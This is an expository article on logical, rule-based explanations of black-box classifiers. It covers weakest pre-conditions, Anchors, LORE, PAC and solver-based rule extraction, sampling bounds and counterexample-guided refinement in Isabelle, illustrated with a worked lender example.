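# Logical explanations of black-box classifiers: pre-conditions, rule extraction and their limits

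## What a logical explanation of a classifier says

A classifier is a function that assigns one class to every input. For example, a lender's classifier maps each loan application to "approve" or "reject". Classifiers are now often produced by machine learning, and the people who use them usually cannot tell from the trained model why an input was assigned its class. The field of explainable AI tries to supply these reasons. A logical explanation does this by restating part of the trained classifier's behaviour in statements of the form "if these conditions hold, the classifier outputs this class". *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) dates the current work on such explanations to 2018 and 2019, though AI researchers had studied explanation since the 1970s.

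An if-then statement of this kind is either true or false of the classifier, so in principle anyone can check it. It describes only the classifier. The rules in *CFIRE* (2025), which describes a method for explaining whole models, concern the class that the model predicts, not the true class, which is unknown. A rule that links income to approval may hold without exception for a lender's model and still predict repayment poorly. A rule also doesn't describe the model's inner workings. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) presents its rules as summaries of broad patterns in the model's outputs, not as accounts of how the model computes them.

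### Features, literals and rules

An input is a list of feature values, such as an applicant's age, income and debts. The feature space is the set of all combinations of those values, including ones that never occur, such as a four-year-old with a mortgage. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) describes a classifier as a total function from the feature space to a finite set of classes, which means that it assigns a class to every possible input. The classifier therefore returns a decision even for the four-year-old, and researchers disagree about whether an explanation has to be right about that decision.

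A literal is an elementary condition on one feature. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, use the word narrowly, for one feature paired with one value, as in "debt = no". Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, lets a literal allow several values, so that "blood type A, B or AB" counts as one, and the same idea takes in ranges such as "age below 30". A rule is a statement "if these literals hold, the classifier outputs this class", and its if-part is the pre-condition. "Credit score at most 649, so bad loan" is a rule that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, obtained for a model of 400 decision trees trained on loans from the website Lending Club. (An anchor is their name for a rule that sampling shows to be very probably right.)

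A logical formula can describe the decisions of a numerical model. Darwiche gives the example of a classifier that takes the results of three yes-or-no medical tests, computes the probability that a patient is pregnant and outputs "yes" if it is at least 0.90. Only eight combinations of test results exist, so a formula can specify exactly which ones receive "yes". Numerical features must first be divided into ranges. Another of Darwiche's classifiers, a decision tree, compares age only with 18 and 40, and body mass index only with 25, 27 and 30. These thresholds divide the feature space into twelve cells, and the tree assigns a single class to each cell.

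### A lender with eight possible applicants

Suppose a lender's model has three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has an income, a debt, and a guarantor who will repay if the applicant does not. The model approves if (income and no debt) or guarantor. Its users do not know this formula and see only its decisions.

| Income | Debt | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | approve |
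| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| no | no | yes | approve |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | approve |
| yes | yes | no | reject |
| no | no | no | reject |
| no | yes | no | reject |

The model approves five of the eight inputs. Four inputs satisfy the pre-condition of the rule "guarantor, so approve", and the model approves them all. A counterexample to a rule is an input that satisfies its pre-condition but receives another class. A rule is sound if it has no counterexample among the inputs it is meant for, so this rule is sound. It covers four of the five approvals and leaves out the applicant with an income, no debt and no guarantor. The rule "income, so approve" also applies to four inputs, but the model approves only three of them. The counterexample is the applicant with an income, a debt and no guarantor.

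Two numbers grade a rule more finely. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the pre-condition that receive the stated class, and coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the pre-condition. Ribeiro and colleagues define both relative to a probability distribution over inputs. For a classifier f, a pre-condition A, a class c and an input z drawn from that distribution:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = c, given that z satisfies A )

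coverage(A) = P( z satisfies A )

If all eight applicants are equally likely, the income rule has precision 3/4 and coverage 1/2. Real applicants are not evenly distributed. If sixty of every hundred applicants with an income also have a debt and no guarantor, the same rule for the same model has a precision of only 40%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the distribution is stated. Soundness over the whole feature space doesn't depend on a distribution, because a single counterexample makes the rule unsound, however rare it is.

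### Weakest pre-conditions

The word "pre-condition" comes from program verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving programs correct. There it means a condition on the machine's state before a program runs that guarantees something about the state afterwards. In 1969, Tony Hoare used pre-conditions that were sufficient for a program not to produce a wrong result. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, asked for conditions that were also necessary, and called these "weakest". Suppose a program should set m to the larger of two numbers x and y, but merely copies x into m. Its weakest pre-condition is x ≥ y, which is true of exactly those starting states from which the program gets the right result. The condition "x exceeds y by ten" would also guarantee the right result, but it excludes many other starting states that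 work.

Dijkstra also had to require that the program finish, but a classifier always returns a class. The weakest pre-condition of "approve" is therefore the condition true of exactly the inputs that the model approves. For the lender, it is "(income and no debt) or guarantor", the model's own formula. Darwiche calls this the class formula and points out that it is a trivial explanation, since every approved applicant would receive the same one. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) describes a trivial explanation at the other extreme, a rule that lists every feature value of the input. "Income, no debt and guarantor, so approve" is sound because only one input satisfies it, but the applicant can't learn from it which of the three facts mattered, or anything about anyone else's case.

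Useful pre-conditions lie between these extremes. If every input that satisfies one condition also satisfies another, the first condition is stronger and the second is weaker. The table gives figures for several pre-conditions of "approve", assuming all eight inputs are equally likely.

| Pre-condition | Inputs satisfying it | Approvals among them | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (approve everyone) | 8 | 5 | 5/8 | 1 |
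| income | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| income and no debt | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| income and no debt and guarantor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| guarantor | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (income and no debt) or guarantor | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5/8 |

In the first four rows, each step adds a literal. Adding "no debt" to "income" removes the counterexample and halves the coverage. Adding "guarantor" then only reduces coverage, since no counterexample remains. Dropping literals restores the coverage but eventually includes the counterexample again. The choice of literal also matters, since strengthening "income" to "income and debt" keeps the counterexample and excludes two approvals, which lowers precision from 3/4 to 1/2.

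Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, observe that provably sound rules are often narrower than they need to be. For example, a medical rule for patients 180 cm tall and aged 56 is less informative than one for heights of 175 to 185 cm and ages of 50 to 60. Their two methods for widening such ranges both preserve soundness. The more thorough one covered up to 72.6% more cases than the simpler one, but took about 56% more computing time.

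A set of rules is complete if it determines the classifier's output for every input it is meant for. "Guarantor, so approve" and "income and no debt, so approve" are both sound and together cover all five approvals, but the pair is incomplete because failing to match an approval rule doesn't imply rejection. Adding "no guarantor and no income, so reject" and "no guarantor and debt, so reject" completes the set, which then has four rules for a model with three features. With hundreds of features, a list of sound rules short enough to read will usually miss many inputs, and a short list that covers every input will usually have counterexamples. Ribeiro and colleagues make the second point about simple stand-ins for complex models. They argue that users can draw wrong conclusions because nobody can tell where the stand-in is faithful.

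### One decision or the whole model

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) separates local explanations, which give the reasons for one decision, from global ones, which aim to describe the overall logic of the model. An applicant who is told "you have a guarantor, so the model approved you" has a local explanation, whereas the four rules above are a global one. A sound local rule still holds for every input that satisfies its pre-condition, so a second applicant with a guarantor can rely on it too.

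Global explanations usually consist of many such rules. *CFIRE* joins them into one formula per class, a list of alternative pre-conditions in which each literal confines a feature to an interval. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts rules from models that classify the nodes of a network, and reports how many nodes a few rules cover. On one artificial network of 700 nodes, the broadest rule applies to 280. On three networks of scientific papers, the ten broadest rules apply to 79.8%, 85.5% and 98.8% of the nodes. Coverage does not show whether the rules are right where they apply, so researchers also measure fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the rule set and the model give the same class.

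### Rules and feature weights

The more familiar kind of explanation is a list of feature weights, one number per feature for its contribution to the decision. SHAP, the best-known tool for this, estimates how much the model's expected output changes when a feature is fixed at its actual value, averaged over the orders in which the features could be fixed. Unlike a rule, such a list ranks features. But it has no pre-condition, and Ribeiro and colleagues object that this makes its coverage unclear. For example, a reader who sees that "not" has a positive weight in a review containing "not bad" may wrongly expect the same in "not good". Weights can also conflict with the logic of the model. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) constructs a model with three features in which the first alone guarantees the decision, whatever values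 the other two take. The first feature's exact SHAP score is 0, because fixing it raises the expected output in some combinations and lowers it in others, and the changes cancel. The two irrelevant features score about 0.08 and −0.5. The example is artificial and does not establish how often this happens in practice, but it shows that a weight of zero does not prove that a feature played no part.

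### Solvers and hard problems

A solver is a program that takes a set of logical or arithmetic constraints and either returns values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. To test a rule, one gives the solver the model's formula, the rule's pre-condition and the constraint that the model predicts a different class. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the rule is proved. For "income, so approve" the solver would return the applicant with an income, a debt and no guarantor. For "guarantor, so approve" it would find that the constraints contradict each other. A rule that has been proved in this way and contains no superfluous feature is called an abductive explanation.

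The solver's task is hard because deciding whether a rule is sound over the whole feature space is coNP-complete, as Amgoud and colleagues note. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Does this rule have a counterexample?" is in NP because one run of the model confirms a counterexample. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and nobody knows a method for such problems whose running time stays within a fixed power of the problem's size in every case. The class coNP contains the reverse questions, in which every "no" has short evidence. "Is this rule sound?" is in coNP because one counterexample proves a "no", though a "yes" may have no short proof. A coNP-complete question is one that is in coNP and is as hard as anything in it.

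These results concern the worst case. Marques-Silva, who helped develop modern solvers, objects to judging practical performance by them, citing the simplex algorithm for linear optimization, which can take exponential time but hardly ever does in practice.

### Three kinds of access

To prove a rule for the whole feature space, a solver needs the model itself, written as constraints. Someone who has the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, can try to write it this way. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call access to the parameters white-box access. Owners of commercial models often refuse to give it.

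A fixed sample of past decisions is easier to get. Checking a rule against one is also fast, since the time grows only with the number of inputs times the number of features. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* gives a rule that holds throughout its data. The pre-condition is an external risk estimate below 63 and a revolving balance above 73% of the credit limit, and the model predicts a high risk of default for all 700 people in the data who meet it. They make up 7.1% of the data, according to the later *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021). This doesn't establish that the model would make the same prediction for a new person who meets the pre-condition. Rules that hold on a sample can also conflict on new inputs. Suppose the lender's sample holds only two applicants, one approved with an income and no debt, the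 other rejected with a debt and no income, neither with a guarantor. "Income, so approve" and "debt, so reject" both fit the sample, but they contradict each other for an applicant with both an income and a debt. Amgoud and colleagues treat such contradictions as a central difficulty of explaining from samples.

Query access, which Casper and colleagues call black-box access, is the ability only to submit inputs and see the classes returned. Somebody with query access can look for counterexamples that are missing from a fixed sample. Eight queries are enough to answer every question about the lender. But each further yes-or-no feature doubles the number of possible inputs, and thirty features give more than a billion. For larger models, the person therefore has to choose which inputs to try, and Casper and colleagues warn that the usual ways of choosing can miss failures that do not appear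 in typical tests.

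## Finding a rule when the model can only be queried

Anchors is the best-known method for finding a rule with query access alone. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to obtain the credit-score rule for the Lending Club model. Anchors starts from one input whose decision needs explaining. It randomly changes that input many times and looks for a few feature values that keep the decision the same while the others vary. In a user study by its inventors, people who saw such rules could predict how a model would behave on new inputs.

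### How Anchors grows a rule

Researchers call these random changes perturbations, and their form depends on the data. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, tested an early version of the method. For tables, they took whole rows from a dataset and overwrote the features in the candidate rule with the values from the input being explained. For images, they divided the picture into patches, kept the patches in the candidate rule and filled the rest with another random image. A model that had recognized a zebra still predicted "zebra" for about 95% of these composites, and the patches in the rule showed that it needed neither four legs nor a head to make that prediction. The method also exposed a fault in a model that answers questions about pictures. For one picture, the model answered "banana" to about 95% of the questions containing the word "What".

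Anchors measures the precision and coverage of a candidate rule r on random variants of the input x. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, write the goal of the search as follows:

maximize coverage(r), subject to P( precision(r) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here τ is the precision the user requires, usually 0.95, and δ is the accepted risk that the rule's true precision is below τ, since the program can only estimate it. Without the coverage term, the program would choose a rule listing every feature of x, which has a precision of 1. The 2016 version looked for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) reports that the standard code for text also looks for the shortest rule, because coverage takes a lot of computation and short rules tend to cover more.

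Suppose the lender from the previous section approves an applicant with an income, no debt and no guarantor, and the variants are the eight possible applicants, all equally likely. The empty rule has a precision of 5/8. Anchors forms one candidate from each feature value. "Income" and "no debt" each have a precision of 3/4, and "no guarantor" has 1/4. None reaches 0.95, so the search extends a leading candidate. Adding "no guarantor" to "income" lowers the precision to 1/2, while adding "no debt" raises it to 1. The search stops with "income and no debt, so approve", which covers a quarter of the variants.

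Extending only the best candidate can miss a good rule. If a model approves whenever two yes-or-no answers agree, each answer alone leaves the precision at 1/2, and only the two together determine the decision. Anchors therefore uses beam search, which keeps several of the best candidates in each round and extends them all. If more than one passes the threshold, it returns the one with the highest coverage.

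### What the samples cost

The program does not know the fractions in the lender example and has to estimate each one from queries. Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe number. If n independent samples satisfy a rule, the probability that the observed precision exceeds the true one by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2t²)

For a margin t of 0.05 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 2.996 / 0.005, or 600 samples. A margin that must hold in both directions requires 738. Halving the one-directional margin quadruples the number of samples to about 2,400.

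Those 600 queries test only one candidate. An input with 14 features produces 14 candidates in the first round, 13 in the second and 12 in the third, so a rule with three literals would take 39 × 600 = 23,400 queries even without a beam. Most of these would go to candidates that a few dozen queries could have ruled out. Anchors avoids this waste by treating the choice of which candidate to sample as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which slot machine to try next. Its algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps a lower and an upper confidence limit for the precision of every candidate. At each step it samples only the leading candidate with the lowest lower limit and the rival with the highest upper limit. It stops when the rival's upper limit exceeds the leader's lower limit by no more than a set tolerance. In the lender's first round, "no guarantor" would drop out early. "Income" and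 "no debt" have exactly the same precision, so without the tolerance the program might sample them forever.

"KL" stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a supposed precision q fits an observed precision p:

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In its simplest form, the lower limit is the smallest q for which n × kl(p, q) does not exceed ln(1/δ). This limit is much tighter than Hoeffding's when p is close to 1, as it should be for a good rule. If all 100 samples receive the right class, the lower limit on precision at 95% confidence is 0.88 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.97 with the KL limit. With the KL limit, 59 correct answers in a row are enough to support a precision of 0.95 at the same confidence.

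The figure of 59 applies only to a rule chosen before sampling began. A rule with a true precision of 0.90 has about a 1 in 500 chance of passing 59 tests in a row, so about two in a thousand such rules would pass. A search over many candidates therefore needs a stricter test for each one, which KL-LUCB applies by widening its confidence limits.

### Why sampling cannot prove a rule

Suppose a rule for approval leaves k yes-or-no features free, so that 2^k inputs satisfy it. Somebody queries all of them but one, and the model approves every time. These answers fit both a classifier that approves the last input and one that rejects it, so no analysis of them can establish whether the rule is sound. For an arbitrary function, a proof therefore takes all 2^k queries. With 20 free features, that is 1,048,576 queries, or about 17 minutes at a thousand a second. With 40, it would take about 35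 years. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, likewise note that exhaustive search is the only way to test an abductive explanation of a black box over the whole feature space.

Random samples are also unlikely to hit a rare counterexample. If only one of the 1,048,576 inputs is a counterexample, 600 random queries have about a 0.06% chance of finding it. The rule's precision is then 0.999999, so it meets Anchors' criterion for acceptance even though it is false.

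The argument assumes that nothing is known about the function. Suppose instead that the lender guarantees that gaining an income, clearing a debt or finding a guarantor never turns an approval into a rejection. One query is then enough to prove the rule "guarantor, so approve". The least favourable applicant the rule covers has a guarantor, a debt and no income. The model approves this applicant, so it must also approve the other three applicants the rule covers.

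Numerical features raise the further question of how wide the ranges in a rule can be. In *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) studied the search for the largest box, meaning one range per feature, in which a given explanation stays correct. They proved that even coming close to the largest box can take roughly as many queries as there are ways to pick half of the features, which is 184,756 for 20 features and about 155 million for 30. Their algorithm instead builds a large box, not necessarily the largest, by finding ranges for single features and merging them step by step. The guarantee is statistical. For example, the user can ask that the explanation be correct in at least 99% of the box's volume, with 99% confidence. The test for this takes at least 459 random points from the box without a single failure.

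### LORE and its invented neighbours

Anchors tests candidate rules directly against the model. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE, which instead trains a small decision tree to imitate the black box near one input and then reads the rule off the tree.

To get training data for the tree, LORE invents neighbours of the input x with a genetic algorithm. It starts with many copies of x, swaps feature values between them, replaces some values at random and keeps the fittest results. After ten generations it stops. Half of the neighbours come from a run with this measure of fitness for a neighbour z:

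fitness(z) = [f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [z = x]

Here f is the black box, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. A bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. A neighbour therefore scores well if it is close to x but not identical to it, and f gives it the same class as x. The other half of the neighbours come from a run that rewards a different class instead. Together, the neighbours cluster around the nearby part of the decision boundary, the border in the feature space where the model's decision changes.

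Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 whose loan application is denied. The applicant's path through the tree gives the rule "if age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900, then deny". LORE then searches the paths that end in "grant" for those with the fewest conditions that the applicant fails to meet. Two paths require only one change, either an income above 900 or a different job. Guidotti and colleagues call these counterfactual rules, and an applicant may find them more useful than the reason for the refusal.

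These rules are all true of the tree, but LORE does not guarantee that the tree imitates the black box well enough for them to be true of the black box too. In tests on data about criminal defendants and German borrowers, the trees scored about 0.99 out of 1 for agreement with the black boxes on the invented neighbours. But on the inputs to be explained, the tree gave a different class from the black box in about 6% of the cases for the defendants and 7.5% for the borrowers, so LORE explained a decision that the black box had not made.

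### Rules that are probably nearly right

Learning theory provides a weaker guarantee than proof. A rule is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random samples, its error rate is below ε. The user chooses ε and δ.

Neider and Ghosh (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, built a tool called pacX on this idea. The user names a class and a region of the feature space. The tool then looks for a formula that is true of exactly those inputs in the region that receive the class, which is the weakest pre-condition restricted to the region. One component proposes a formula that fits all the examples collected so far. Another tests it on random inputs and sends back any mistakes as new examples. In round i the number of random inputs is

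(1/ε) × ( i ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ), rounded up

With ε and δ both at 0.05, the test uses 74 inputs in the first round, 88 in the second and 199 in the tenth. The number has to grow because each round is another chance to accept a bad formula. With these sizes, a formula whose error rate is ε or more passes round i with probability at most δ/2^i, and these probabilities add up to less than δ however many rounds there are.

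The guarantee limits the share of all random inputs that both lie in the region and contradict the formula, so it is weak when few random inputs lie in the region. If only 4% do, a formula that is wrong everywhere in the region still meets an ε of 0.05. To avoid this, the user has to draw the test inputs from the region itself.

The guarantee also applies only if pacX finishes. On a toy decision tree that recognizes fish among zoo animals, it found the correct formula, "has fins and does not breathe", in 0.42 seconds with about 130 random inputs. On neural networks trained on three real datasets, it reached its 300-second time limit after spending almost all of that time proposing formulas. The formulas it had by then were short, with six to seven conditions on average, but their accuracy was only 0.69, 0.85 and 0.89, and Neider and Ghosh could not certify them.

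For rules about single decisions, Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* that most query-only methods are heuristics without guarantees, and that solver tests have often found their explanations incorrect. They know of one earlier exception, *Provably Efficient, Succinct, and Precise Explanations* (2021) by Blanc, Lange and Tan. Its algorithm uses queries to work out the branch of a decision tree that an input would follow, without writing down the whole tree. It guarantees a short, precise explanation only for most randomly drawn inputs, so it could fail for a particular applicant. Koriche and colleagues consider the algorithm's running time prohibitive in practice.

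Their own method draws m random inputs, records the model's answers and passes everything to a solver. The solver picks at most k feature values of the input x so that the resulting rule makes as few mistakes as possible on the sample. The rule here has to predict the class of x for every input that satisfies it and the opposite class for every other input. If there are d yes-or-no features, the number of samples needed is

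m ≥ (2/ε²) × ( k ln d + ln(2/δ) )

With a sample of this size, the rule's expected error is at most ε above that of the best rule of the same length, with probability 1 − δ. For five literals out of 60 features and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives a sample size of about 19,300. With 1,000 samples, the number reported for the experiments, ε rises to about 0.22.

Koriche and colleagues stress that this guarantee, too, holds only on average over random inputs. A rule that covers 1% of all inputs can be wrong on nearly every input it covers and still have a total error of only 1%. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. The rule "guarantor, so approve" has no counterexample, but when used to predict the outcome for everyone, it has an error of 1/8 because it wrongly rejects the applicant with an income, no debt and no guarantor.

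In tests with neural networks on 25 datasets, the solver's rules had a lower error than those of Anchors on every dataset. On credit approval data, the error was 12% for the solver and 97% for Anchors. The gap is this large partly because the test used uniformly random combinations of yes-or-no features. These features came from splitting each original feature into ranges, and a real value falls into only one range, so most of the combinations are impossible. The solver took up to 60 seconds per rule, while Anchors took less than one.

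### Rules from a fixed sample, and partial knowledge

If the model cannot even be queried, a table of its past decisions can still provide an explanation. Cooper and Amgoud define a sample-based abductive explanation as a smallest set of feature values that has no counterexample in the table. To find one, they start with all n feature values of the input and check them one at a time, dropping each value that can be removed without allowing a counterexample. With m rows in the table, this takes on the order of m × n² steps. For 1,000 rows and 20 features, that is about 400,000 steps, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

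Cooper and Amgoud illustrate the drawback with a classifier that outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both present, or if features 3 and 4 are. Their table has six rows, and every row with feature 1 also has feature 2. "Feature 1, so class 1" is therefore a correct explanation of the table, even though the classifier outputs 0 for an input that has only feature 1, because no row records such a case. They accept this drawback in exchange for speed.

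People often know something about a classifier beyond a list of its past decisions. In *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems*, Liu and Lorini (2022) represent this partial knowledge as the set of classifiers that a person cannot rule out. The person knows that an explanation is correct only if it is correct for every classifier in the set.

In their example, software decides whether to accept conference papers based on their significance, originality, clarity and anonymity. An author knows that the software accepts papers with all four merits, that it rejects papers that are not anonymous, and that an additional merit never hurts. Suppose it accepts her paper, which is significant, original and anonymous, but unclear. The software may accept anonymous papers that are original or clear, in which case the smallest explanation is "original and anonymous". Or it may accept anonymous papers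 that are significant, in which case the smallest explanation is "significant and anonymous". Her paper's three merits are sufficient together in both cases, but one of them is unnecessary, and she can't tell which. She therefore knows a sound rule but does not know any abductive explanation.

Liu and Lorini show that this cannot happen to someone who knows the classifier completely, provided the number of possible inputs is finite. Partial knowledge can still be enough for some decisions. If the software had rejected a paper that wasn't anonymous, the author would know a smallest explanation at once. For her own paper, she could decide between the two candidates by querying a paper that is significant and anonymous but neither original nor clear.

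### Unstable rules and narrow rules

The theory of Anchors is clearest for simple text classifiers. Lopardo and colleagues analysed models that add up a weight for each word and classify a review as positive if the total is above zero. The standard code perturbs a review by deleting each word outside the candidate rule with a probability of one half. Take a review with the words "great" (weight 3), "fine" (1) and "slow" (−2). If the rule is "great", that word always stays and the total is positive whichever other words are deleted, so the precision is 1. If the rule is "fine", the total is positive in three of the four equally likely cases, so the precision is 0.75. They proved that, under mild conditions, the search keeps only words that support the decision and adds them in order of influence until the rule is precise enough. The proof covers an idealized version of Anchors that examines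 every possible rule. In experiments on three sets of reviews, the actual program mostly behaved the same way.

The match was worse for reviews that were easy for the model to classify. Several short rules often pass the threshold for such a review, and the program picks one at random. A user who runs it twice on the same review may therefore get two different explanations that both satisfy the criterion, and one run doesn't show how many other rules would have done equally well. Sampling error adds to the variation. When Koriche and colleagues increased the number of samples on four datasets, their own method's error fell, while that of Anchors was much less stable.

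Rules can also become so long that they apply to almost no other cases. Near the decision boundary, a small change in almost any feature may reverse the decision, so the rule has to constrain nearly all of them. Pasquato, Trevisan and colleagues warn of this in *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023), where they apply Anchors to a model of 1,000 decision trees. The model uses six features to predict whether a star cluster contains an intermediate-mass black hole. For the cluster NGC 6401, where the model was only 54% confident, the rule has six conditions and a coverage of 1.9%.

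Pasquato and colleagues' results suggest that the boundary is not the only cause. The model was more than 99% confident about the cluster FSR 1735, yet the rule for it also has six conditions and covers just 0.6%, which would be one of the study's 161 real clusters. This may be partly because Anchors divides numerical features into ranges before searching for a rule. The rules listed in the study repeat the same thresholds for central brightness (458.30, 4,371.87 and 16,864.96), whether or not the model's behaviour changes there. The Alan Turing Institute counts such arbitrary thresholds among the limitations of Anchors, along with the possibility that the search finds no suitable rule.

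Yu and colleagues recently made Anchors faster by reusing rules from earlier explanations. Their method stores unfinished rules with a precision of about 0.8. For a new input, it retrieves the rule of the most similar earlier input and replaces each literal with the closest match in the new input, so "best" may become "nice". The usual search then starts from this rule instead of an empty one. For Llama 3 8B, a language model used to sort film reviews into positive and negative, this cut the average time to explain one decision from 513 to 59 seconds and the number of samples by 87%. For decision-tree models, a small neural network and an image classifier, the method was 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast as the original.

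The rules for Llama grew from 4.3 to 5.4 literals on average, and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Their precision stayed nearly the same because rules still have to pass the same threshold. The confidence that a rule meets this threshold depends on δ, which Yu and colleagues report as 0.6. Taken literally, their formula accepts a rule if there is a 40% chance that its precision reaches 0.95.

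## Refining a pre-condition with counterexamples

A counterexample shows that a rule is false and hints at how to repair it. The usual procedure is to propose a pre-condition, search for a counterexample, change the pre-condition to deal with it, and repeat until the search finds none. Neider and Ghosh's tool pacX works this way, using random inputs to search for counterexamples. Computer scientists who work on automatic program generation call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

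Suppose the proposed rule for the lender is "income, so approve", and the search returns a counterexample, the applicant with an income, a debt and no guarantor. Adding "no debt" makes the rule sound but leaves out the approved applicant with an income, a debt and a guarantor. Adding "guarantor" also makes it sound but leaves out the approved applicant with an income, no debt and no guarantor. The most cautious change excludes only the counterexample and keeps all three approvals. With a thousand counterexamples, however, this would produce a rule with a thousand exceptions, too many for anyone to read.

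All of these changes make the pre-condition stronger. Finding the weakest pre-condition also requires searching for the opposite mistake, an approved input that the pre-condition excludes. "Income and no debt" excludes three approved inputs, all with a guarantor. Adding "or guarantor" includes them and gives the model's own formula. However, adding an "or" can never remove a counterexample, because every input that satisfied the old condition also satisfies the new one.

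*FuzzFeed* (King, Koutavas and Kovács, 2025) searches for both kinds of mistake in pre-conditions for Java programs that work on arrays. A large language model proposes a weakest pre-condition in Dijkstra's sense. Fuzz testing, which runs the program on many automatically generated inputs, then checks approximately whether the proposal is valid and whether it is weak enough. The model gets the results and tries again.

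The guarantee from a finished loop depends on how thoroughly it searched for counterexamples. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) includes searches that return only counterexamples below a fixed size. For example, a check limited to ten steps will pass a design that first fails after eleven. The paper also considers a learner that keeps only its latest proposal, not the earlier counterexamples. Discarding them is harmless if every change adds a literal to the pre-condition with "and", because excluded inputs then stay excluded. If the learner rewrites the whole condition, it may let an old counterexample back in.

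### A world of states and actions

*Explanation of Black Box AI for GDPR related Privacy using Isabelle* (Kammüller, 2022) introduced the precondition refinement cycle, which runs the loop inside the proof assistant Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. *Explanation of Student Attendance AI Prediction with the Isabelle Infrastructure Framework* (Kammüller and Satija, 2023) revised the cycle and applied it to a second example.

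Both papers use a framework that Kammüller had built in Isabelle to study insider attacks. *Higher Order Model Checking in Isabelle for Human Centric Infrastructure Security* (2023) lists airplane safety and auctions among the framework's earlier applications. The framework describes a situation as a set of states. In the credit example, a state records where each person is, their salary and other data, what they are allowed to do, and which credit requests are open or decided. The state also contains the classifier, in effect as a table of inputs and answers, so query access is enough to fill it in. Actions lead from one state to another. A person can move house, get a higher salary or file a request, and the credit institute can evaluate the request by looking up the classifier's answer.

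Two operators from temporal logic, the logic of statements about time, describe what can happen in such a model:

EF p: some sequence of actions leads to a state in which p is true

AG p: p is true in every state that any sequence of actions can reach

The cycle proves EF statements using attack trees, which security engineers draw to plan for break-ins. The root of the tree is the attacker's goal, such as opening a safe, and the branches are smaller attacks that achieve it, either as alternatives or as steps that must all succeed. Kammüller (2018) defined when such a tree is valid in *Attack Trees in Isabelle*. A single step is valid if, from every starting state, some action leads to a target state. A sequence is valid if each step begins where the previous one ended, and a set of alternatives is valid if together they cover all the starting states.

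Kammüller proved that if there is a valid attack tree for reaching p, then EF p is true. The converse holds when the set of starting states is finite and non-empty. The machine-checked proof is in *Attack Trees*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs. In the refinement cycle, the "attack" is an unwelcome decision, and the tree lists the actions that lead to it.

### Counterfactuals as forks in a path

To change a pre-condition, the cycle compares a refusal with a counterfactual, an alternative course of events that ends in the desired outcome. Researchers usually look for the counterfactual that changes the input least, and they measure the change numerically. Kammüller objects that a well-known method of this kind, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, needs the classifier's function as an input and handles only quantities such as salary, not features such as location and ethnicity.

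Kammüller's definition uses the actions instead. A state s is the closest common predecessor of two states s′ and s″ if

s leads to s′ and to s″, and every state that leads to both also leads to s

This is the last state from which both the refusal and the desired outcome can still be reached. The counterfactuals of a refusal are the states with the desired outcome that lie on another branch from such a state. If no action in the model changes a person's date of birth, then "had you been born earlier" doesn't count as a counterfactual, which helps anyone who wants advice they can follow.

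The definition doesn't rank the counterfactuals it allows. A small pay rise and a move across the country count as equally good if both are on branches from the same fork. Kammüller and Satija suggest adding a measure specific to each application, such as the distance between two locations.

### The three steps and the credit example

Let DO(A), for "desired outcome", mean that the current state records a positive decision for person A. The cycle has three steps:

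1. Prove EF (not DO(B)) for the person B who wants an explanation. The attack tree gives a path to the refusal.
2. Find a counterfactual in which B gets the desired outcome, identify the condition that made the difference, and add it to the pre-condition.
3. Try to prove, for every person A, that AG (if A satisfies the pre-condition, then EF DO(A)). If the proof fails, take a person who satisfies the pre-condition without having the desired outcome and return to step 2. If it succeeds, stop.

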